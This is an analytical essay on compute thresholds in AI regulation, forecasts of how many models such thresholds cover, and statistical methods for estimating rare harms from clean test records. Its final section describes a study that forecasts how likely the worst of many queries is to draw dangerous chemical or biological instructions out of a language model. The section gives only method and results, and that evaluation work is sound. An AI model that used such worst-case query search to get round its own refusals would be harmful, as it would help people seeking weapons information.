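The reasons for any threshold lawmakers choose will change as training compute grows. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to five-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles in about half a year, grows tenfold in roughly a year and a half, and grows 64- to 125-fold in three years. If growth kept to that pace, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run in December 2023 would be about a hundredth of the largest run's compute in December 2026.

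This matters to a regulator with limited staff. If an office can examine 15 models a year properly and 60 qualify (both numbers are invented), each gets a quarter of the attention it needs, and the dangerous ones get no more than the rest. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They also warn that any cut in the threshold would greatly increase the number of models in scope. Officials need a forecast of that number before they can plan for it.

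Society may also adapt. A model that can find flaws in most companies' software is less of a threat once those companies have used similar models to fix those flaws. Doing the same harm then takes a more capable model, so X in the quantile rule rises.

Better algorithms, by contrast, lower X because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If algorithms improved threefold a year (an invented rate), a dangerous ability that took 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. A developer could then train a model with that ability without reaching the American threshold, even if they weren't trying to avoid it.

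Which of these pressures is strongest depends on what the threshold is for, and Erben and colleagues do not rank them. Regulators who want early notice of "what is coming down the pipeline" should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, while those who want to cover every model that can do a certain dangerous thing should lower it as algorithms improve. The table below shows how quickly the two thresholds diverge, assuming that the largest run is now 10^27 and grows 4.5-fold a year, and that algorithms improve at the invented threefold rate.

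| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| Compute needed to match a 10^26 model of today | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the two moving lines differ by a factor of about 2,500, and the fixed threshold is too low for one aim and too high for the other.

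### Fixed, moving and reviewed thresholds

A fixed threshold helps developers plan, because a company designing next year's training run knows what its duties will be. The disadvantage is the drift shown in the table, which lawmakers can correct only by passing another law.

Erben and colleagues suggest linking the threshold to the frontier, for instance by keeping it one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. The number of covered models would then stay more manageable as compute grows. But outsiders often know least about the compute used in the largest runs. Later evidence about OpenAI's data centre would at least double Epoch's listed figure for GPT-4.5, and under this rule, doubling the estimate for the largest run would double the threshold for everyone. Erben and colleagues mention the growth trend across many frontier models as a more robust reference.

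A more basic problem with a frontier-relative threshold is that a model can drop out of coverage because a competitor has trained a larger one, even though the model is no safer than before. This makes little sense if the law is meant to control a particular danger, though it is acceptable if the purpose is to direct scarce attention to the newest systems.

The other option is to have officials review the threshold at regular intervals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Erben and colleagues want reviews twice a year, in which officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become and how much more efficient algorithms have become. At the growth rate above, the compute used in the largest training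 run roughly doubles between half-yearly reviews, but would grow 16- to 25-fold between reviews two years apart.

Who can act on a review matters as much as how often it happens. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above 10^26 submit models for federal testing, and its amendment procedure is much stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

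Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a Commerce Department official reviews the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and may raise it by regulation but not lower it. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those advances are the main reason to lower a threshold.

Because the bill lets the department raise the threshold but not lower it, there is reason to start low. The department can fix a threshold that is too low by regulation, but if it is too high, Congress has to legislate again, and dangerous models may go uncovered in the meantime. The bill starts with the higher of the two thresholds in common use, which is the riskier choice unless its drafters are confident that danger begins well above 10^26.

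### Correcting individual mistakes

Updating the threshold changes it for every provider. The AI Act also lets a provider rebut the presumption for a single model above the threshold, and lets the European Commission designate a model below it. The provider can contest a designation under a procedure in the Commission's guidelines.

These procedures change how much misses and needless coverage count in the quantile rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials would find and designate half of the dangerous models that the threshold misses. The harm from a miss would fall from four times to twice the harm from needless coverage, the quantile would rise from 20% to 33%, and the best threshold would rise from 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^25. If rebuttals also halved the harm from needless coverage, the ratio would return to four and the best threshold to 1.4 × 10^25.

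Rebuttal probably works better than designation. A provider with a harmless model above the threshold knows that it is covered, holds the evidence and has a strong incentive to present it. Designating a dangerous model below the threshold is harder because its provider has no such incentive, so officials must first suspect a problem. The benchmark methods described earlier may help them identify models that perform far better than their declared compute would suggest. On balance, this favors a lower threshold than a regulator would choose if both procedures worked equally well.

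The lower EU threshold of 10^23 is only indicative, so it is even less binding. The American state definitions have no procedure for exempting a model above the threshold or including one below it, so a badly chosen number stays in force until someone changes the definition.

### Whether compute tracks risk at all

All of this assumes that training compute is a useful indicator of danger. Cohere, which develops language models, argues in a policy primer that compute tracks risk poorly. A good deal of evidence supports Cohere's view, some of it from people who favor thresholds.

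Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI's o1, for example, became better at hard problems partly by working on them for longer in use, which does not add to its training compute. Distilled models weaken the link further because their training totals leave out the parent model's compute. The link between capability and harm is weaker still, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

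Lennart Heim, one of Erben's co-authors, and Leonie Koessler have replied to this line of criticism that compute should serve only as a first filter. It would identify the models that need a closer look, and the developer's obligations would then depend on tests of those models. Such a filter has to be cheap and available early, but it can be wrong fairly often. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud company can help check it, and large amounts are expensive enough that most small firms stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues know of no other measure that meets all of these requirements as well.

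The reply is convincing as a defence of filters, but it does not fit existing laws very well. In the EU, a provider above 10^25 FLOP takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models as soon as the presumption applies, before any closer look. If crossing the line led only to a short screening test, needless coverage would burden providers very little, and the quantile rule would give a much lower threshold than any now in force. Heavier automatic duties require a more accurate filter and make Cohere's objection stronger.

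If a dangerous model stays below the compute threshold, its developer is outside the process altogether and the model never reaches the later test, unless officials designate it. The AI company Anthropic supports a compute threshold but acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. A capability threshold would track danger more closely but would be harder to apply before training, when there is no model to test.

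### The advice to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argued that the existing threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials would do better to examine a manageable number of frontier models thoroughly. They relied on designation to capture any dangerous model below the new threshold.

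Their argument is mostly about regulators' capacity. They do not claim to have found that danger begins at 10^26, and they allow that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to include a broader range of models. They also say they would likely have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models arrived. A regulator with more staff, or less confidence that it can find dangerous small models, could accept all of their evidence and still keep the threshold at 10^25.

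The European Commission consulted the pool of experts they belonged to when it wrote its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines restate the 10^25 threshold, as does the text of Article 51 that the Commission publishes. Guidelines could not have changed the threshold, because the Act itself sets it and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a separate legal instrument that the Council or Parliament can block.

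The advice also shows that a large increase in a threshold can still lag behind growth in training compute. If the Commission had followed it, the EU threshold would have risen tenfold within about three years of the political agreement. At the growth rates above, the largest training runs would have grown more than tenfold in that time, so the new threshold would have been further below the largest runs than the original was at the start.

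### The American dispute over 10^25

The year after Europe's advisers recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic proposed 10^25 for the United States. Its June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

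In October, Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, a former Trump White House AI adviser, attacked it the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He wrote in the opening, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

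Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed cutoff, and argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning seeking rules that would burden its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is strongly sympathetic to Sacks, reports that Anthropic has long denied this and points to the exemptions for smaller developers in legislation it has supported.

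The factor of 100 is plausible because growth of four to five times a year for three years would raise 10^25 to roughly 10^27, although 10^27 is an estimate with the usual measurement error. If the law is meant to cover the frontier, Sacks has a strong case. Even the rule of staying one order of magnitude below the largest run would set the threshold at 10^26.

Anthropic says it based its criteria on its understanding of what it takes to train potentially dangerous models. A model's distance from the frontier does not show whether it is dangerous. A dangerous model is still dangerous after someone trains another with 100 times the compute, and if algorithms have improved, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be more dangerous than an old one trained with the same amount.

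Sacks would do better to argue from experience. Models around 10^25 have been in public use for years. If this record rules out any danger point below 10^25, it removes the lowest 16% of the earlier invented distribution, which had a median of 10^26 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The 20% quantile of what remains is 3.6 × 10^25, about two and a half times the previous answer of 1.4 × 10^25. The record therefore supports going somewhat above Anthropic's figure, but not as far as 10^26, let alone 10^27. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those models used older techniques.

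For someone who believes that danger begins around today's frontier, with a median of 10^27 and the same spread, 10^25 is the best threshold only if missing a dangerous model is about 43 times as bad as covering a harmless one. Some people would accept that ratio for a catastrophe that kills thousands, but Sacks presumably would not, since he has said that there is no evidence for the level of alarm about AI.

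The complaint about small firms depends less on the compute threshold than on the financial tests. A training run above 10^25 is no longer expensive by industry standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch placed above that threshold, seems to have cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A well-funded start-up could pay for that, but Anthropic's framework would not cover the company until it had $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would mainly exempt large companies that train medium-sized models.

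Sacks's point about what would happen "eventually" is stronger. The framework adjusts the revenue test for inflation, but AI revenues may grow much faster than prices. If they do, more companies would meet the test each year unless an agency used its annual review to prevent that.

By contrast, under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a frontier developer is "large" only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A "very large" developer, which would face assessments by licensed outside organisations, must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from AI, spends $200 million a year on developing it, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It meets both of Anthropic's tests. Under the House text it is a frontier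 developer, but it spent only $600 million over three years, so it is not a large one and would not have to publish a safety framework.

A bill with a lower compute threshold can still be weaker overall. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the draft's threshold is ten times lower. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model. These limits reduce the burden on a company that the law covers by mistake, and under the quantile rule a smaller burden justifies a lower threshold.

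Both texts may still change. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The update adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves. This danger may depend more on how a developer uses its models internally than on how much compute went into any one of them.

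## Forecasting how many models a threshold will cover

Erben and colleagues based their advice to raise the EU threshold largely on a forecast of how many models it would cover. Regulators need such a forecast before they can hire staff, request a budget or judge how many companies will bear the cost of the rules.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a July 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years and called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The office had 40 people working on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's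 AI Office work on AI safety*. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

The AI Office's workload depends on how many companies and how many models a threshold covers. The European Commission says the office prefers to hold compliance talks with providers, but officials may also evaluate individual models. If a threshold covered ten companies with eight models each, that would mean ten sets of talks and up to 80 evaluations. The projections below count models, so they overstate the number of companies.

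### From total compute to a count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, begin with all the compute that the world will use for AI, because that total limits how many large models anyone can train. Their historical data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, whose combined training compute grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. A separate forecast by Romeo Dean puts the growth of all AI computing at 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight, which they admit is a subjective choice:

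0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 4.1

They then subtract the compute used to serve customers and run experiments. This leaves 40% for training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models no larger than a fraction *m* of the year's largest run together use about a fraction *m*^*k* of that year's training compute, where *k* is close to 1. If *k* is exactly 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run use 10% of the compute, and models within one order of magnitude of the largest run use the other 90%. Models in the next order of magnitude down use 9%, those in the one below that use 0.9%, and so on.

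The last input is the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning let vary between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. Their program fills each size band with models until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. It does this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a median and a 90% interval.

We can do a rough version by hand. Suppose the largest run uses a share *s* of the year's training compute. Models in the top band then range from 0.1*s* to *s*, with a geometric mean of 0.32*s*. Since the band has 90% of the compute, it holds about

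0.9 ÷ 0.32*s* = 2.8 ÷ *s* models

That is about 6 models if the largest run takes half of the compute, and 56 if it takes 5%. The next band has a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so it holds the same number.

The formula no longer includes the year's total compute. Growth in total compute makes the largest models bigger without putting more models close to them, so Kumar and Manning's median forecast for new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year. This result follows largely from their assumptions, though the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 (7, 19, 16 and 11) also show no clear trend.

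The number of models above a fixed threshold grows by more each year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.1-fold a year, that run moves another 0.6 orders of magnitude above the threshold annually. With about 15 models per order of magnitude, each year adds about nine more new models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 imply 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

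### What the projections give

These are Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows give running totals at the end of each year, and the last gives the number of new models that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
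| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, instead starts from the largest run and works down. Epoch's researchers project the size of that run from investment, chip speed per dollar and training time, which together imply that it grows 4.6-fold a year. They assume that the number of notable models released annually grows by 18% a year, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run by 11%. They estimate the sizes of the other models from the pattern between 2010 and 2024. Their median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

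The two methods give similar forecasts for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models. For the end of 2027, their medians are 47 and about 80.

Epoch also projects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030 in a conservative scenario, where spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive one, where it reaches $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch attaches no probability to either scenario, so the range between them is not an interval in the sense used earlier, and its width cannot be compared directly with Kumar and Manning's. Epoch checked the scenarios against the electricity supply and cut the assumed investment in the median and aggressive ones, because their first versions required an implausible amount of power in 2030.

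Erben and colleagues, who also used Epoch's data, give by far the widest range, from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25, across three dates (August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026). Because a running total cannot fall, the 25 must be for August 2025 and the 2,007 for August 2026. The range therefore includes a year of growth as well as uncertainty.

Neither end of the range is very believable. The low end is doubtful because Epoch had already counted about 30 such models in April 2025. At the high end, 2,007 models would need at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Kumar and Manning estimate that notable models used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute in 2023. If that grew 4.1-fold a year, the total from 2023 through 2026 would be only 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Even at the historical growth rate of 6.3-fold a year, half of all training compute would have to go to models barely above the threshold, although most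 of it normally goes to the largest models. Starting from total compute rules out forecasts like this, which is a good reason to prefer it to extrapolating the count alone.

### Why similar data give different counts

All these forecasts depend on which models the database includes. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, researchers cite it heavily, many people use it or it cost over $1 million to train. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones do not. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A projection based on the 84 would miss about three-quarters of the models.

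A similar gap is likely at 10^25. By 2028, that threshold may be about three orders of magnitude below the largest runs, almost as far below them as 10^23 was in 2025. Kumar and Manning say their medians are probably too low for this reason, and their intervals do not account for it. As a possible correction, they tried giving smaller models a larger share of the compute, with *k* between 0.5 and 0.7. This raised the median for 2028 from 165 to 359 models, with an interval of 205 to 637.

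Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a separate model. Epoch counts training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, as one. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, there may legally be two models where Epoch would list one. Other differences reduce the legal count. For instance, the projections include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, but the EU rules do not apply to them.

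The assumed spread of compute matters about as much. Epoch found that using the spread from 2010 instead of 2017 could change the forecast by up to a factor of two. In Kumar and Manning's method, the most influential guess is the largest run's share of the total. When they gave more weight to high shares, their 2028 median forecast for the number of models above the 10^25 threshold fell from 165 to 137. There is only one observation of this share per year, and it has ranged from about 10% to 46% since 2020.

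### How an error in growth compounds

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 10 models exceed a threshold today and a forecaster expects the count to grow 1.5-fold a year when it actually triples each year.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 |
| Actual | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Actual ÷ forecast | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Because the forecaster's estimate of annual growth was off by a factor of two, the forecast count is off by a factor of eight after three years. If the growth rate had been right and the starting count off by a factor of two, the forecast would be off by only a factor of two after the same period.

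An error in the growth of compute has a different effect, because the count rises more slowly than compute does. Suppose the largest run is now 10^26 FLOP, there are 15 new models a year per order of magnitude, and compute doubles each year when the forecaster expected it to quadruple. After three years, the forecast for the largest run is eight times too high. Over the same three years, the forecaster expected 99 new models above 10^25 FLOP and there are 72, a fairly small error. Above 10^27 FLOP, the forecaster expected 15 and there are none.

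Kumar and Manning's tests show the same pattern. When they raised the weight on the historical growth rate from a tenth to a half, their median forecast for 2028 rose by 30% at the 10^25 threshold, from 150 models to 195, and nearly tripled at 10^27, from 15 to 41. Missing models are the main source of error far below the frontier, and the growth rate is the main source close to it, so regulators cannot avoid forecasting error by choosing a higher threshold.

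The 4.1-fold assumption may already be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold, and Kumar and Manning's historical figure includes that year. Dean's forecast fits the new data more easily. It combines 2.25-fold growth in available computing power with a 1.5-fold annual rise in the share that AI developers use. But that share cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually stop.

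### Comparing the forecasts with actual counts

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for their forecasts, but it is weakened by their having used the same years to choose the inputs. Epoch AI ran a harder test by predicting the number of new models in 2024 from data up to 2022. Its predictions were off by five models on average across the four highest thresholds, and by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019. About 20 models passed 10^25 in 2024, so an error of five is not trivial.

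The table shows the public counts, all of which come from Epoch's data.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 possible | 2 |

The last row is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, and six are within 20% of the threshold. A direct calculation for Inflection-2.5 gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch lists it at 10^25 because it performs better than an earlier model from the same company that used 10^25 FLOP. Epoch added Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training.

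If developers had kept announcing about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP, the average Epoch AI found for 2024, the count would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, matching Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But the list still stood at 33 in November 2026 and lacked later models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, so it can't be used to check their forecast. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, well above the EU threshold.

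The forecasts for the 10^26 threshold look too high so far. The mid-2025 list has two models above it, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4, also from xAI, brings the count to three, and the later evidence about GPT-4.5's data centre may bring it to four. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 was 3 to 11 models, and Epoch's median was about 10.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since then, in line with Epoch's long-term trend for language models, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have used their compute for other things, such as serving customers, or they may have trained much larger models without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute.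 Public data don't show which explanation is right, and a regulator should expect fewer models above a threshold under the first than under the second.

Notifications under Article 52 put the European Commission in a better position to find out how many models a threshold covers. The article also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Even just the total on a given date would let forecasters test their methods, if they allowed for models that companies keep off the European market.

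## Estimating the rate of rare harms from few or no observed cases

The number of models above a threshold does not show how often any of them will cause harm. Developers and evaluators test models before release and usually observe none of the gravest harms. That result is consistent with a wide range of true rates, including some that are alarming for a product people use millions of times a day.

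### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent tests of a model and sees no harm. If *p* is the probability of harm in one use, each test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

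*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without harm, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows for 300 harms a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the bound to one harm a day would take three million tests without harm.

The 3 is for 95% confidence, and for 99% it would be 4.6. It also rises if the tests produce any harm. At 95% confidence, it becomes 4.7 for one case, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One harm in 10,000 tests would therefore raise the upper bound to about 470 harms a day, although the observed rate of one in 10,000 gives an estimate of 100 a day.

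The bound is an upper limit, not a best estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. To say how probable it is that the rate lies below the bound, which the 95% does not tell us, the evaluator also needs a view of which rates were plausible before the tests.

### How much the prior decides

Bayesian statisticians express that view as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates. For a rate, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each rate *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The probability of seeing *k* harms in *n* tests is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. Its mean is

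(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore works like imaginary earlier tests, with *a* harms and *b* clean results. The table gives the expected harms per million uses under three priors when no test shows harm.

| Prior | Before testing | 100 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests | 1,000,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 500,000 | 9,800 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Jeffreys (*a* = ½, *b* = ½) | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
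| Confident (*a* = 1, *b* = 99,999) | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

After 100 tests, the estimates from the uniform and confident priors differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and the tests have barely changed the confident one. An evaluator who then reports "10 per million" is reporting the prior, whether it came from earlier models or from experts' probabilities. After a million tests, the two estimates almost agree.

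When no harms have been observed, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give rate estimates that differ by a factor of about two, whether there have been a million tests or a billion. The uniform prior acts like adding one imaginary harm to the observed count, and the Jeffreys prior like adding half of one. With no real harms to count, the estimate is proportional to the amount added. With ten real harms, the estimates would differ by only about 5%.

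Under the uniform prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3 ÷ *n*, the same bound as the rule of three gives. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% bound is about 1.9 ÷ *n*.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have a much longer safety record than any AI model, and the harm is easier to define. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined whether test driving could show that such cars are reliable. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are no deadlier would take

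3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8) = 275 million miles

without a single death. Showing that they are half as deadly would take 550 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability would require millions, if not billions, of miles, and that developers would need other ways of testing.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is about the average for human drivers, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that the cars are no deadlier.

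On its safety page, Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of counting them separately, because it considers the distance its cars have driven too short for a significant comparison of deaths alone. Its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than it would expect from human drivers on the same streets, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, so between zero and three were fatal, excluding any crash for which Waymo could not get the police report.

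| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. The same three crashes give an upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles for serious injury or death, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 21, so the cars are clearly better by this measure. To conclude that they also kill fewer people, an analyst has to assume that serious crashes are fatal about as often for driverless cars as for human drivers. That is plausible, but the miles driven so far are too few to confirm it.

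The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Waymo's human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road. Waymo also counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the human crash count would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

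Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of its most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off. The rate of harm caused by the driving software alone would therefore be lower over the same miles. But those miles combine many versions of the software, so if the latest version has a new flaw, the miles driven by earlier versions will make it hard to detect in the overall rate.

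### Extrapolating from near misses

A simple count of harms discards information about how likely each one was. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in a million chance of complying or a one in ten chance, and the count is zero either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that chance for each query, calling it the elicitation probability, and then forecasts the highest value in a larger set of queries.

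The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the predicted −log *p* for the worst query by the same factor.

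Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries, 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.5 for a million. The most dangerous of a million queries would then succeed about once in 340 attempts, although no query in the test had a probability above one in a million.

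The forecast is sensitive to the few worst queries. If the worst query in 1,000 had an exponent of 6.5 instead of 6, the same calculation would give one success in about 3,100 attempts, a ninefold difference. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one setting, where 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all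 the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that without repeated sampling. The forecasts also depend on queries in deployment resembling those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The tests extrapolated by three orders of magnitude at most, while companies may need to forecast from a thousand queries to billions.

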